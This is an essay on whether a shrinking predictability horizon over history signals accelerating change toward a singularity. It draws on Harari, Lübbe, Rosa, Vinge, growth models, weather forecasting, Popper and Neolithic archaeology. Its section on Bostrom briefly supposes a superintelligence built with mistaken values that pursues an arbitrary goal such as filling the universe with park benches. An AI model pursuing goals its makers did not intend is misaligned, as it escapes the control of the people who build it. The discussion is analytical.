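# Does a shrinking predictability horizon in human history show that change is accelerating towards a singularity?

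## The argument from a shrinking horizon, and who has made it

The predictability horizon of a society is how far ahead its members can foresee the conditions they will live under. Historians, sociologists and writers on technology have often claimed that it has shrunk over human history. In the usual telling, a Neolithic farmer could count on life staying the same for a thousand years or more, a medieval peasant for several generations, and a person today for only a few years. Many people take this sequence as evidence for accelerating change, the thesis that technological and social change speeds up over time. Some also infer that the horizon will keep shrinking until nobody can foresee anything. They often identify that point with the technological singularity, a supposed future transition that would radically change human affairs and is usually tied to machines more intelligent than people.

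The argument has three steps, and a person can accept one without accepting the next:

1. The horizon has shrunk. People in earlier periods could rely on or foresee the future further ahead than people can now.
2. Accelerating change is the reason. The horizon shrank because the rate of change rose, and not for some other cause.
3. The shrinking will continue until it reaches a singularity.

Historians can look for evidence that the horizon has shrunk, but that evidence alone would not show that acceleration is the cause. The horizon might also have shrunk because people now ask more detailed questions about the future than their ancestors did, or because a larger share of change may come from discoveries that nobody can anticipate. Extrapolating the decline to a singularity also depends on its shape, because a quantity can fall for ever without reaching zero.

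### What "horizon" can mean

"Horizon" can refer to two different quantities. The stability span is how long the main features of daily life actually stay the same. A family that cooks on the same kind of gas stove for forty years has a stability span of forty years for cooking, whatever it expected when it bought the stove. The forecast horizon is how far ahead forecasts of a given question are still better than a simple guess. For weather, the simple guess is the average for the place and time of year. A forecast for tomorrow is much better than that average, but a forecast for a particular day two months away is no better.

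The stability span can change without the forecast horizon changing, and vice versa. A small child's shoe size has a stability span of a few months, yet parents can use a chart to foresee years of growth. Meteorologists have lengthened the forecast horizon for rain by days over the past half-century, but this has not made the weather steadier. Conversely, villagers who fear raids and bad harvests may live much as their grandparents did and still not know whether their village will be standing next year.

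How far ahead anyone can see also depends on how detailed the forecast must be. Someone who predicts which jobs will exist will usually go wrong sooner than someone who predicts only that most people will farm.

The three usual examples mix these quantities. No Neolithic forecast survives, so the farmer's thousand years can only be a stability span, but the "few years" given for a person today is often how far ahead that person can predict.

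### Harari's thirty-odd years

The best-known recent version comes from the historian Yuval Noah Harari. In *Homo Deus* he wrote that a European of 1016 could fairly easily have predicted the Europe of 1050. A dynasty might fall, raiders might appear without warning, or a natural disaster might strike, but kings and priests would still rule an agricultural society made up mostly of peasants, and famine, plague and war would still afflict it. By contrast, he argued that in 2016 we had no idea what political system Europe would have in 2050, how its job market would work, or even what sort of bodies Europeans would have.

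Harari's *21 Lessons for the 21st Century* (2018) moves the comparison to China. People living there in 1018 knew that the Song dynasty could fall before 1050, that Khitan armies could attack from the north and that millions could die in epidemics. But they took for granted that most people would still farm or weave, rulers would still need people to staff their armies and offices, women would still be subordinate to men, life expectancy would still be about 40 and human bodies would be the same. So parents knew what to teach their children. Poor children learned to plant rice or weave silk, richer boys learned the Confucian classics, calligraphy or fighting on horseback, and richer girls learned to be obedient wives. Harari wrote that nobody now knows what people will do for a living in 2050, how armies and bureaucracies will function or what relations between the sexes will look like, and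 that much of what children learn today will probably be useless by then.

Harari gave a third version in an interview, this time starting from the year 1017. He said that prediction is harder than ever before because technology is developing so rapidly (Wang, 2017, *In a tech world*).

In each of the three versions, the two spans are equally long, at between 32 and 34 years. Harari is therefore claiming that the predictability horizon was more than about a third of a century away a thousand years ago and is closer than that now, without measuring it in either period. His wording also shifts between what medieval people could predict and what they felt convinced of, which could have been wrong however firmly they believed it.

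He also gives different reasons for the change in the two books. In *Homo Deus*, he argues that people act on what they learn about society, which changes society and makes the knowledge out of date. The more knowledge there is, the faster this happens. In *21 Lessons*, he emphasizes technologies that could re-engineer bodies, brains and minds, which earlier upheavals left alone. A reader could accept the second reason and doubt the first. Neither passage extends the trend to a date at which foresight ends.

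### The contraction of the present

Social theorists make a more exact version of the claim, which they call the contraction of the present (in German, *Gegenwartsschrumpfung*), a term from the philosopher Hermann Lübbe. In a mid-1990s lecture, *Die Nähe des Unbekannten* ("The Nearness of the Unknown"), Lübbe said that the time for which people can count on fairly constant conditions of life, production and work is shrinking. As he put it, the unknown future moves ever closer to the present.

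His clearest example is a factory. A textile manufacturer in Württemberg or St Gallen who installed new machines around 1850 could run them until they wore out, which took about thirty years. An heir who replaced them in 1880 and kept the new ones as long would have gone out of business, because competitors' machines were improving so quickly that his needed replacing after about fifteen years. The stability span of this part of working life had halved within two generations. Another example, about foresight, is the planning of a new university in Dortmund. In the late 1960s the planners followed the architects' advice and began a compact campus outside the city, so that scholars would keep running into one another. After they had built the first 120 million marks' worth, the prevailing theory changed, and the experts now wanted institutes scattered across vacant sites in the town.

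Lübbe also noticed that people were planning further ahead even as the future they could rely on was shrinking. Pocket diaries had once covered a single year, but by the time of his lecture firms were handing out three-year diaries, and one forecasting company had printed a long-range calendar running to 2010. Companies that sell forecasts had hardly existed sixty years earlier. He saw no contradiction in this, because he thought people work harder at prediction when they can no longer take the future for granted.

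Lübbe explained the loss of foresight with an argument he credited to Karl Popper. We may know a good deal about the future, but we cannot know what we will learn, or we would know it already. The more this future knowledge shapes how people live and produce, the less anyone can predict how they will live. The argument concerns the source of change, not its speed, so a society transformed by discoveries at a steady pace would also be hard to predict.

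In a later essay, *Wissenschaftlich-technischer Fortschritt und gesellschaftliche Verantwortung*, Lübbe argued that the number of culture-changing innovations per unit of time has grown exponentially since the Palaeolithic. He saw this growth as continuous over the very long run but as a series of spurts at closer range, including one in the Middle Ages, which brought spectacles, three-field crop rotation and better ploughing, and another in the 19th century. He concluded that predictability falls as the pace of innovation rises. This is the shrinking-horizon argument over nearly its full historical range, from stone tools to the present. But Lübbe did not argue that this leads to a singularity. He thought that institutions and individuals can absorb only so much novelty at a time, and he expected the benefits of progress to meet diminishing returns.

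In *What Is Social Acceleration?*, a chapter of his book on the subject, the sociologist Hartmut Rosa turns Lübbe's idea into a definition of the acceleration of social change. He uses two terms from the historian Reinhart Koselleck: the "space of experience", roughly what people have lived through and learned, and the "horizon of expectations", what they think is coming. The present is the period in which the two match, so that people can draw conclusions about the future from past experience. The past is what no longer holds, and the future is what does not hold yet. Social change accelerates when the rate at which experiences and expectations lose their power to guide action increases. Gros, in *Phenomenological reflections on the disorienting effects of social acceleration*, gives everyday examples: people replace their devices before they have properly learned to use them, and young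 workers can no longer plan their whole lives around one occupation and one family, as Rosa believes people could between the 1950s and the 1970s.

Rosa distinguishes the acceleration of social change from technical acceleration, such as faster trains or chips, and from the hurried pace of individual lives. A faster processor changes society only if people change what they do. Factories changed when they first adopted Frederick Taylor's methods of timing and dividing labour, but social change would count as accelerating only if they reorganised at ever shorter intervals. Rosa also allows that the present may contract at different speeds in politics, work and the family, and may even expand in some areas.

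In the popular form of the argument, accelerating change explains why the horizon has shrunk. Rosa defines accelerating social change as a contraction of the present, so establishing one establishes the other, with no causal step between them. He acknowledges that such change is hard to measure. He reports a favourite piece of evidence, that radio took 38 years to reach 50 million listeners, television 13 years to reach as many people and the internet barely 4 to make as many connections. Yet he writes that sociologists have not agreed on what social change is, which indicators track it or which innovations count as fundamental, so the claim that it is accelerating also lacks a firm basis. The historian Peter Laslett, whom Rosa cites, distinguished nineteen types of social change and still found that researchers had to rely on impressions when asked whether change was speeding up.

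### The singularity as a limit on prediction

The argument's last step, from a shrinking horizon to a singularity, owes most to the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (1993), an essay for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, he predicted that technology would produce greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He called the event a singularity because at that point "our old models must be discarded". He wrote that science-fiction writers had felt its effect early. They had once been able to set their strangest inventions millions of years away, but when they extrapolated carefully, they now ran into "an opaque wall across the future" not far ahead.

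That is a report of a shrinking horizon from people who look ahead for a living, but Vinge does not attribute the wall to speed alone. He quotes the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam's recollection, published in 1958, of a conversation with John von Neumann about the "ever accelerating progress of technology", which seemed to be approaching some essential singularity beyond which human affairs as we know them could not continue. Vinge remarks that von Neumann was apparently thinking of normal progress. Vinge himself considered superhuman intelligence essential to the singularity. Without it, he expected hardware to level off and progress to end in a glut of technical riches. Von Neumann's version is therefore closer than Vinge's to the argument from the three farmers and peasants.

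The 1993 essay mentions neither black holes nor event horizons, though later writers often credit it with the comparison in which the singularity hides the future as an event horizon hides whatever has fallen in. Its only image from physics is a shock wave in a compressible flow, which moves closer as the flow passes a critical speed. Vinge used the black hole in a short opinion piece in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983, which he lists in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* as his first venture into print on the singularity. There he likened the coming transition to the knotted space-time at the centre of a black hole. The centre is not the event horizon, and physicists can predict what happens to an object that crosses the event horizon.

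Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2010) lists nine meanings of "singularity". The first is "accelerating change", meaning exponential or faster growth in technology, accompanied by economic and social change. The fifth, "prediction horizon", is credited to Vinge: rapid change or the emergence of superhuman intelligence makes the future impossible to predict from present knowledge and experience. This definition covers both von Neumann's argument, which rests on rapid change, and Vinge's, which rests on superhuman intelligence. The other seven meanings are self-improving technology, an intelligence explosion, the emergence of superintelligence, a shift to new forms of organisation, a crisis brought on by complexity, the inflexion point at which growth stops speeding up and begins to slow, and infinite progress in finite time. Sandberg adds that few people, if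 any, think the last of these plausible. If the singularity is the inflexion point, it marks the moment of fastest change, and a horizon that depended on the rate of change would lengthen again afterwards.

Yudkowsky (2007), a writer on artificial intelligence, had already reduced the field to three schools, each with a modest core claim and a strong one:

| School | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
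| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself; change is faster today than 500 years ago, and was faster then than 5,000 years ago | Technology follows smooth curves, so one can date coming inventions with fair precision |
| Event horizon | Technology will soon improve on human intelligence and make the future different in kind | To know what a superhuman mind would do one must be as intelligent, so the future after it is absolutely unpredictable |
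| Intelligence explosion | Smarter minds can design still smarter ones | Each improvement sets off more than one further improvement, up to the limits of physics |

Yudkowsky argued that the schools' core claims support one another, while their strong claims tend to conflict. His example is a forecast for 2099 that extends Moore's law, the steady growth in the power of computer chips, past the arrival of machines smarter than people. Anyone who makes this forecast assumes that the growth stays smooth, which the intelligence-explosion school denies, and that people can predict what a superhuman mind will do, which the event-horizon school denies.

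This conflict matters to the shrinking-horizon argument because the thesis that change accelerates does not by itself imply an unforeseeable future. Believers in its strong form expect a short stability span but a long forecast horizon, at least for the dates of inventions. Ray Kurzweil, whom Yudkowsky places in this school, is known both for charts of accelerating progress and for dated predictions decades ahead.

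In a 2011 online discussion of a draft FAQ about safe artificial intelligence, a reader questioned whether the horizon has to keep shrinking. The draft presented the singularity as an event horizon for prediction. The reader objected that people already have trouble modelling the future, and that the world had probably turned out rather unlike what experts expected 25 years earlier. If the event horizon is the limit of a "shrinking predictability timescale", the reader asked, what are the arguments for and against that timescale only ever decreasing? The reader added that technological progress sometimes slows, halts or reverses for decades or centuries. Someone replied that an FAQ exists to explain and define, and that counterarguments would be out of place in it, but did not answer the question. The three usual examples cannot settle it, because they are spread over some ten thousand years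 and would fit equally well if the horizon had lengthened for centuries at a time between them.

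## What a shrinking horizon would imply about growth

A shrinking horizon implies a singularity only if it shrinks in a particular way, which depends on the kind of growth behind it. Suppose a single number, x, represents the state of technology, and people can rely on their present way of life until x has changed by some set amount. The stability span, H, is the time this change takes. People who make the argument rarely say whether the amount is a proportion, such as a doubling, or a fixed quantity, such as a hundred new inventions. The choice matters because ordinary exponential growth shortens the time needed to add a hundred inventions but leaves the doubling time unchanged.

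### How the span changes as x grows

If x grows exponentially at rate g, the time it takes to multiply by k is

H = ln k / g

where ln is the natural logarithm. At 2% a year, x doubles in about 35 years, whether it starts at one or at a million. People living amid steady exponential growth see x double about once a generation, as their grandparents did and their grandchildren will. The doubling time shrinks only if the percentage rate itself rises, which means that growth is faster than exponential.

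Now suppose that a way of life becomes outdated once x has gained a fixed amount, a. Under exponential growth this takes

H = (1/g) ln(1 + a/x)

If x grows 2% a year and a is 100 units, the span is about 35 years when x is 100, just under five years when x is 1,000 and six months when x is 10,000. Once x is much larger than a, the span roughly halves each time x doubles. It keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, because adding 100 units always takes some time.

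Lübbe's exponential growth in culture-changing innovations fits this formula. If it takes a fixed number of innovations to make a grandparent's advice useless, the time this takes has been shrinking since the Stone Age but will never reach zero. The horizon could therefore shrink and change could accelerate without leading to a singularity. The number may not be fixed, however, because one more device may matter less to people who own a thousand than to people who own ten. If it takes a doubling of the stock of innovations to upset a way of life, exponential growth does not shorten the time at all.

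Hyperbolic growth is different. It follows the formula x = C/(T − t), where t is the present date, C is a constant and T is the date at which the formula becomes infinite. To multiply x by k, the time left before T has to fall to 1/k of its present length, so

H = (T − t)(1 − 1/k)

If H is the time x takes to double, it is always half the time left until T. If T is a century away, x doubles in 50 years, again in 25, again in twelve and a half, and so on, with infinitely many doublings before the century ends. x grows at a rate of 1/(T − t), which is 1% a year when T is a hundred years away and 10% a year when it is ten years away. Plotted against the date, H falls in a straight line and reaches zero at T, the finite-time singularity.

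But a shrinking doubling time does not prove that growth is hyperbolic. Suppose x initially grows at 1% a year and the growth rate doubles every century. The doubling time is 57 years at the start, 31 years after one century, 16 after two and 8 after three, but it never reaches zero. According to Sandberg, Kurzweil's "law of accelerating returns" has this form, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially.

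The span can also shrink for a while and then lengthen. On a logistic curve, x grows almost exponentially at first and then levels off below a ceiling. Sandberg suggests that knowledge would follow such a curve if the universe held only a finite number of useful facts. With a ceiling of 1,000 and early growth of about 2% a year, x takes 35 years to climb from 10 to 20, two years from 495 to 505, and 35 years again from 980 to 990. Someone looking back from the midpoint would see that the span had always been shrinking.

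| Growth of x | Time to multiply by k | Time to gain a fixed amount |
|---|---|---|
| Same amount every year | Lengthens | Constant |
| Exponential | Constant | Shrinks, never to zero |
| Exponential, at a rate that itself grows exponentially | Shrinks, never to zero | Shrinks, never to zero |
| Hyperbolic | Shrinks to zero at T | Shrinks to zero at T |
| Logistic | Nearly constant, then lengthens | Shrinks to the midpoint, then lengthens |

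Sandberg discusses an equation from growth theory in which knowledge, X, grows at a speed of gX^φ. The exponent φ expresses how strongly existing knowledge helps people to produce more. If φ is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If φ is even slightly above 1, growth is hyperbolic and X becomes infinite at a definite date. If X now grows at 2% a year, that date is 500 years away for φ = 1.1 and 50 years away for φ = 2, the value that gives the simple hyperbola above. The difference between 1 and 1.1 would be very hard to detect in historical data, yet it determines whether the formula has a singularity.

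Some economists have argued that φ must equal 1. They reject any larger value because knowledge cannot become infinite in finite time, and any smaller value because knowledge would then have started from zero at a definite date in the past. Sandberg thinks this is too much to expect of a simple model. A hyperbola could describe growth well up to the present and for some time to come, then stop applying before T because of something the model omits. He treats the model's infinite value at T as a sign that an abrupt change of regime is likely before then. So even if the span were falling in a straight line towards zero, that would be a reason to expect the pattern to break.

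### Fitting a date to three spans

A worked example shows how much we can infer about T from the usual three cases. It assumes predictability horizons of 1,000 years for a farmer in 6000 BCE, 100 years for a peasant in 1200 CE and 10 years for a person in 2026. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured them.

If growth is hyperbolic, the spans should lie on a straight line that reaches zero at T. Between the farmer and the peasant, the span falls by 900 years in 7,200 years. A line through those two points reaches zero in about 2000, but the span in 2026 is still ten years. A line through the peasant and the modern person reaches zero in about 2118. That date depends heavily on the figure for today. Two people could easily disagree about whether ordinary life now stays the same for 5 years or for 20, and the line reaches zero in about 2070 with the first figure and about 2232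 with the second.

The date also depends on the decline being a straight line, but a constant percentage decline would fit the two points equally well. If the span has fallen by the same percentage each year since 1200, it will be nearly eight years in 2118 and one year in about 2850, and it will never reach zero.

All three points lie fairly close to one line, as they would if growth were hyperbolic, but the way people choose the numbers could also produce this pattern. The farmer's 1,000 years and the peasant's 100 years are each about an eighth of the time between that person and us. Anyone who describes remote periods in proportionally larger units will get spans that shrink towards the present, and the line through them will reach zero at about the time of writing, whenever that is.

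A span that stays constant within each era and drops between eras fits the three points perfectly. Suppose the span was 1,000 years until 3000 BCE, then 100 years until 1800, and has been 10 years since. If the span is a doubling time, growth was exponential in each era, at about 0.07%, 0.7% and 7% a year. The span would then have changed only twice in eight thousand years, and it would not be shrinking now. A third drop might come next year or never, and we can't tell which from the three points. Both patterns have serious defenders. Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a hyperbola to world population in 1960, and the economist Robin Hanson has described economic history as a series of exponential modes.

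Telling a line from steps requires spans from dates in between. The line that reaches zero in 2118 gives a span of 56 years in 1600 and 24 years in 1900, whereas the steps give 100 years in 1600 and 10 years in 1900. A finding that daily life changed faster in 1900 than it does now would be evidence against the line, but not against the span having shrunk since the Neolithic.

### Why fast change need not be unpredictable

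So far H has measured how long conditions last, which differs from how far ahead people can forecast them. Anyone who knew C and T could use the hyperbola to calculate x for every date before T. The stability span would shrink to almost nothing as T approached, but the forecast horizon would still reach T. Real growth is less regular than a hyperbola, though some forecasts of computing power stayed accurate through decades of rapid change.

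Conversely, a system can be hard to predict without changing any faster than before. The standard example in physics is chaos, in which small errors grow exponentially. Two states of the system that start almost alike move apart at an average rate λ, which physicists call the Lyapunov exponent. Boffetta, Cencini and colleagues, in *Predictability*, give the time for which a forecast stays within a chosen tolerance as roughly

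H = (1/λ) ln(tolerance / initial error)

Suppose a forecaster measures today's temperature to within half a degree, can accept an error of four degrees, and finds that errors double every two days. The error reaches four degrees after three doublings, so the horizon is six days. Instruments ten times as accurate would extend it to between 12 and 13 days, and instruments a thousand times as accurate would extend it to about 26 days. Boffetta and colleagues therefore say that the horizon depends mainly on λ and only very weakly on the initial error. In *Physics of complex systems* (2022), "prediction horizon" means 1/λ alone, which in this example is just under three days.

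The formula partly supports the popular argument, since acceleration can shorten the horizon. If everything in the system happened twice as fast, λ would double and the horizon would fall from six days to three. But the forecaster could restore the six-day horizon by measuring the temperature eight times as accurately. The horizon therefore shrinks only if the process speeds up more than the forecasting improves.

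The formula holds only while errors remain small. Aurell, Boffetta and colleagues (1996), in *Predictability in the large*, point out that for larger errors, or in systems that change on many timescales at once, the horizon may be unrelated to λ. They add that "predictability" means little until one specifies the feature being predicted and the size of the disturbance. In temperate latitudes forecasters could predict the weather about ten days ahead, but nobody could predict from one moment to the next how the wind would blow at a street corner. Large features usually stay predictable for longer than small ones. Likewise, people's foresight may seem to have reached further in the Middle Ages than it does today partly because we ask coarser questions about that period.

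### A forecast horizon that grew

Meteorologists have measured how far their forecast horizon has lengthened. A common test uses the height at which air pressure is 500 hectopascals, around five kilometres up. They correlate the predicted departures from the usual height for the time of year with the observed ones, so predicting that January will be cold doesn't improve the score. A correlation above 60% counts as useful and one above 80% as highly accurate. In *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction*, Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet (2015) found that, by this measure, forecasts for three to ten days ahead had improved by about one day per decade, so a six-day forecast had become as good as a five-day forecast ten years earlier.

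According to the World Meteorological Organization's *Weather and Climate Forecasting*, skilful forecasts ten days ahead were "little more than a dream" when the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) started work in the 1970s. The centre achieved them in February 2010. In *How Far into the Future Do Weather Prediction Models Have Skill?*, the meteorologist Cliff Mass (2026) writes that thirty years ago responsible forecasters would have smirked at a forecast for more than four or five days ahead. A reader who joined the US National Weather Service in the mid-1970s replied that the limit then was about three days and is now about eight.

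Progress is not perfectly steady. In *Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts*, Haiden, Janousek and colleagues (2025) saw no clear improvement over the latest year in another ECMWF measure, the number of days before the correlation falls below 80%, although other scores reached new highs. They estimate that machine-learning models lead the centre's physics-based model by about a third of a day. According to ECMWF's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), the centre's own machine-learning forecasts typically reduce error by 5–15% in the medium range.

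Forecasters gained these extra days through better observations, models and computers, but there may be a limit to what they can gain. Aurell and colleagues restate a scaling argument by the meteorologist Edward Lorenz, in which errors spread from small eddies in the air to larger ones. An eddy half as wide turns over in about 63% of the time, so its errors spread sooner. Each time forecasters halve the width of the smallest eddies they can observe, they therefore gain only about 63% as much extra warning as they did from the previous halving. These gains add up to a finite total, so this argument, unlike the simple chaos formula, sets a limit on the horizon even for perfect instruments.

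Meteorologists have long put the limit of day-by-day forecasts at about two weeks. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace this figure to work from 1966 in which errors doubled every five days. They tested the limit with GraphCast, a machine-learning weather model. For 732 starting times in 2020, they used the weather that followed to adjust the starting conditions, then reran the forecast. The adjusted runs had 86% less error at ten days. A smaller set of runs, adjusted more finely, still had some skill at 33 days.

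These runs used knowledge of the outcome, so they are not forecasts, and nobody yet knows how to find such starting conditions in advance. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same starting conditions to a different model, the error fell by at most 21%, which suggests that many of the adjustments compensated for GraphCast's own faults rather than describing the weather more accurately. Still, the experiment casts doubt on two weeks as a fixed limit.

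The horizon also depends on what is being forecast. Bauer and colleagues put it at hours to days for small-scale events, one to two weeks for severe weather, about a month for large-scale patterns and about a season for shifts in the global circulation. Someone who used to ask about the coming month's weather and now asks about individual thunderstorms might conclude that forecasting had become worse, even though meteorologists had become better at both.

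The predictability horizon also varies with the forecaster. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) describes a forecasting tournament in which the best participants were more accurate 300 days ahead than the others were 100 days ahead. The questions were political, such as whether Greece would remain in the European Union. Some participants could predict three times as far ahead as others, even though the world was changing at the same speed for all of them.

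That paper also quotes a thought experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who ask what the 20th century would have been like if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. This kind of unpredictability does not depend on the speed of modern change. A medieval kingdom's future could also depend on whether a queen bore a son, and its subjects could not foresee that any better than we could.

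### Knowledge that nobody has yet

The atmosphere obeys the same laws from one decade to the next, whereas human societies change as people invent things. Karl Popper thought such differences made it impossible to predict history. *Karl Popper*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets out his argument. Most scientific predictions are conditional, saying only that if one thing happens, another will follow. Astronomers can predict the date of an eclipse unconditionally because the solar system is isolated, stable and repetitive. Human society has none of these features, so the fact that we can predict eclipses is no reason to expect that we can predict revolutions.

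Popper's better-known argument, which Lübbe borrowed, concerns knowledge:

1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences the course of human history.
2. No scientific predictor, human or otherwise, can predict its own future results, so no society can predict scientifically what it will later know.
3. Therefore no society can predict the future course of its own history.

The conclusion is strongest for events that depend on the content of a discovery and weaker for broad questions. One can expect people in 2050 to need food without knowing what biologists will have discovered by then. Some forecasters also predict the pace of discovery without predicting its content, for example by extending a trend in computing power.

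Popper objected to forecasts of that kind. He argued that a scientific law holds everywhere, but a trend lasts only as long as the conditions behind it, so a trend alone cannot support an unconditional prediction. The same objection applies to anyone who uses Popper in the shrinking-horizon argument, because a date for the singularity is an unconditional prediction from the horizon's downward trend. If he is right that nobody can predict history, then nobody can predict when foresight will end by extrapolating from past horizons.

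Popper's argument applies to a Neolithic village too, so it can explain a shrinking horizon only if discoveries that upset people's expectations have become more frequent. If such discoveries arrive at random, at an average rate of r per year, the chance that none arrives within H years is e^(−rH), which falls to one half when H = ln 2 / r. People therefore have an even chance of going about 69 years without one if they arrive once a century on average, and about 14 years if they arrive once every twenty years.

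Harari's explanation in *Homo Deus* also starts from knowledge. He argues that people make knowledge out of date by acting on it, which he calls the paradox of knowledge. *We had better understand what is happening and make up our minds*, an extract from the book, contrasts human development with the weather, which is "oblivious to our predictions". If experts discovered the basic laws of the economy, banks, governments and customers would use them to gain an advantage, and the laws would soon stop holding.

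His historical example is Karl Marx's prediction that workers would overthrow capitalism, beginning in leading industrial countries such as Britain, France and the United States. In Harari's telling, capitalists read Marx too, became alarmed, improved workers' lives and brought them into the political system, so the revolution never reached those countries. A forecast could defeat itself this way, but the example does not establish that Marx's did. His forecast might have failed even if no capitalist had read it, because governments had other reasons to give workers the vote.

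Physicists who study predictability usually avoid this problem by assuming that the observer is outside the system. Boffetta and colleagues say that they always do this, so that nobody has to predict the effects of their own prediction. Harari is right that people who forecast human affairs are not outside the system. But a forecast can sometimes allow for people's reactions. For example, 60,000 drivers might use a motorway if nobody made a forecast, but one driver stays at home for every two cars that the radio predicts. If the radio predicts 60,000 cars, only 30,000 turn up. If it predicts 40,000, then 20,000 drivers stay at home and exactly 40,000 turn up, so the forecast is correct even though everyone has heard it and many have acted on it.

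The paradox therefore depends on how people react to forecasts and on whether forecasters understand that reaction. It is most convincing for markets and wars, where people gain by doing what their rivals do not expect. There, the horizon could shrink because forecasts spread more widely and people act on them sooner, even if machines and products changed no faster.

### Bostrom's reply to Vinge

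Vinge argued that minds greater than ours would make the future unpredictable. In a 1998 comment on this argument, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three ideas that are called the singularity: extremely rapid change, the arrival of superintelligence and unpredictability. Sandberg credits him with making this distinction first. Bostrom doubted that unpredictability would hold even if both of the other ideas were true. He noted that it is a strong claim, because it means that we cannot know what the later world will be like, not merely that we know little so far. Anyone who believed this would have no reason to try to make the transition go well, because they could not predict the effects of their actions.

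Bostrom predicted that a superintelligence would spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If many independent agents were competing, he thought economic reasoning would explain some of their behaviour. He also argued that people might foresee much more from the values of the first superintelligence, because its makers would choose those values and it would be powerful enough to reshape the world to suit them. One could list the values its makers might plausibly give it and work out what kind of world each would lead to.

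Bostrom acknowledged that the argument from values holds only if the makers succeed in giving the machine the values they intend. If they make a serious mistake, the machine could pursue almost any goal. His example is a superintelligence whose only purpose is to turn the universe into as many park benches as possible. Anyone who knew about the mistake could still easily describe that outcome, but the makers would not know they had made it.

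Bostrom's examples are also very general. Vinge could accept that a superintelligence would expand into space and still have no idea what people would do all day, which is the kind of thing Harari says parents can no longer foresee. Bostrom granted that people might know what a superintelligence valued and still be unable to calculate what it would build or imagine what living in that world would be like. He compared them to goldfish trying to understand us, but argued that people could still make useful predictions about minds they did not fully understand.

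## The Neolithic: was daily life stable for thousands of years?

The longest span in the argument is the thousand years over which a Neolithic farmer's daily life is said to have stayed the same, and it is also the hardest to check. The Neolithic is the period in which people farmed but still made their cutting tools mainly from stone. Farming began in south-west Asia about eleven thousand years ago and reached Britain by about 4000 BCE, some 1,500 years before metalworking did. Neolithic villagers could not write, so archaeologists have to infer how long a way of life lasted from houses, bones, seeds and pots, and from estimates of their age.

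### Houses on the same spot for centuries

Some of the best evidence for stability comes from Çatalhöyük, a settlement in central Turkey. Ian Hodder, in *More on history houses at Çatalhöyük*, dates its main mound to between 7100 and 6000 BCE and cites an estimate of 3,500 to 8,000 inhabitants at its height. They lived in mud-brick houses packed so closely that they entered through the roof. They often rebuilt a house on the same footprint, reusing the stubs of the old walls, and in some places they did so at least six times. *Ancient Mitochondrial Genomes Reveal the Absence of Maternal Kinship* assumes that a typical house lasted three or four generations. If so, a stack of seven houses represents about 500 to 700 years of life on one plot.

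The residents also kept doing the same things in the same places. In one stack of houses, they repeatedly set pots into the floor at the foot of the ladder. By matching teeth to jaws, Hodder's colleagues worked out that residents also dug up bones from a grave in one house and reburied them in the house that replaced it. Some of the continuity was practical, because old walls made firm foundations and fixed the plan of the next house. But Hodder argues that the layout of activities sometimes repeats too closely for the walls to explain. His team has wholly or partly excavated 53 buildings and has never found one without an oven.

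Villagers elsewhere in Anatolia rebuilt their houses in the same way. *Ground beneath their feet* (2016) mentions Çayönü and Aşıklı Höyük as examples and suggests that people may have maintained some houses on one spot for hundreds of years.

Crops stayed in use far longer than houses did. Farmers in south-west Asia were growing domesticated einkorn wheat by about 8000 BCE. Ötzi, the man whose frozen body hikers found in the Alps in 1991, ate einkorn shortly before he died in about 3300 BCE. Egyptians relied on emmer, another of the first domesticated wheats, until after Alexander the Great conquered Egypt in 332 BCE.

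Some tools and techniques also changed very little. *The Pace of Cultural Evolution* (Perreault, 2012) mentions microliths, small stone tools that hunter-gatherers in northern Asia used for at least three thousand years before anyone farmed. It also gives the example of a complicated technique, Japanese sword-making, whose steps stayed essentially the same for nearly 700 years.

Yet life at Çatalhöyük changed a good deal over its eleven centuries. According to Hodder, people in the later levels left more space between houses and less often built a new house directly on top of the old one, and households became more economically independent. *Female lineages and changing kinship patterns in Neolithic Çatalhöyük* (2025) analyses the genomes of 131 people. It reports that people buried in the same building were frequently close relatives in the early centuries but often unrelated in later periods.

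Pottery could change quickly too. Stockholm University's *Two new papers in Science* (2025) describes a "European style" of pottery that suddenly appears in western Anatolia while the local genetic profile stays the same. The residents had apparently adopted the new style without a large influx of newcomers.

How stable the houses look also depends on how slowly archaeologists dig. James Mellaart, who excavated Çatalhöyük in the 1960s, finished a building every 1.6 working days on average. Hodder's team spent five years on one house and part of the house beneath it, and found that the residents had constantly altered their homes. The residents moved ovens, added platforms, and painted walls and then plastered over the paintings, leaving up to 450 thin layers of plaster. Mellaart missed many of these alterations, so the houses he excavated seemed to have changed less than they had.

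### Villages that grew and then emptied

Archaeologists often trace the rise and fall of early farming populations by adding up radiocarbon dates. A radiocarbon date is a range of years, some more probable than others. Researchers sum these probabilities for all the dated samples from a region, assuming that more people leave more charcoal, bone and seeds. They then simulate what the total would look like if the population had grown steadily, and check whether the real curve differs from the simulated ones by more than chance would explain. Stephen Shennan and colleagues applied this method to central and north-western Europe in 2013 and found that the arrival of farming led to a boom in regional populations, followed by a bust.

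*The Neolithic Demographic Transition in Europe* (2014) checks population estimates from radiocarbon dates against cemeteries. It uses the juvenility index, the share of children and teenagers among the dead, excluding those under five. This share is high when a population has many births. The cemeteries and the radiocarbon dates both point to growth after farming arrived. The radiocarbon dates also show a statistically significant collapse. The cemeteries support the collapse less strongly than the growth, because they show only a dip about 1,200 years after the transition began, which could be due to chance.

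*Explaining population booms and busts in Mid-Holocene Europe* (2023) describes the same pattern in most regions, where the population declined within a few hundred years of the boom. Individual settlements grew for several generations before they shrank or their inhabitants left. Further booms and busts followed until the Bronze Age, although the population rose overall.

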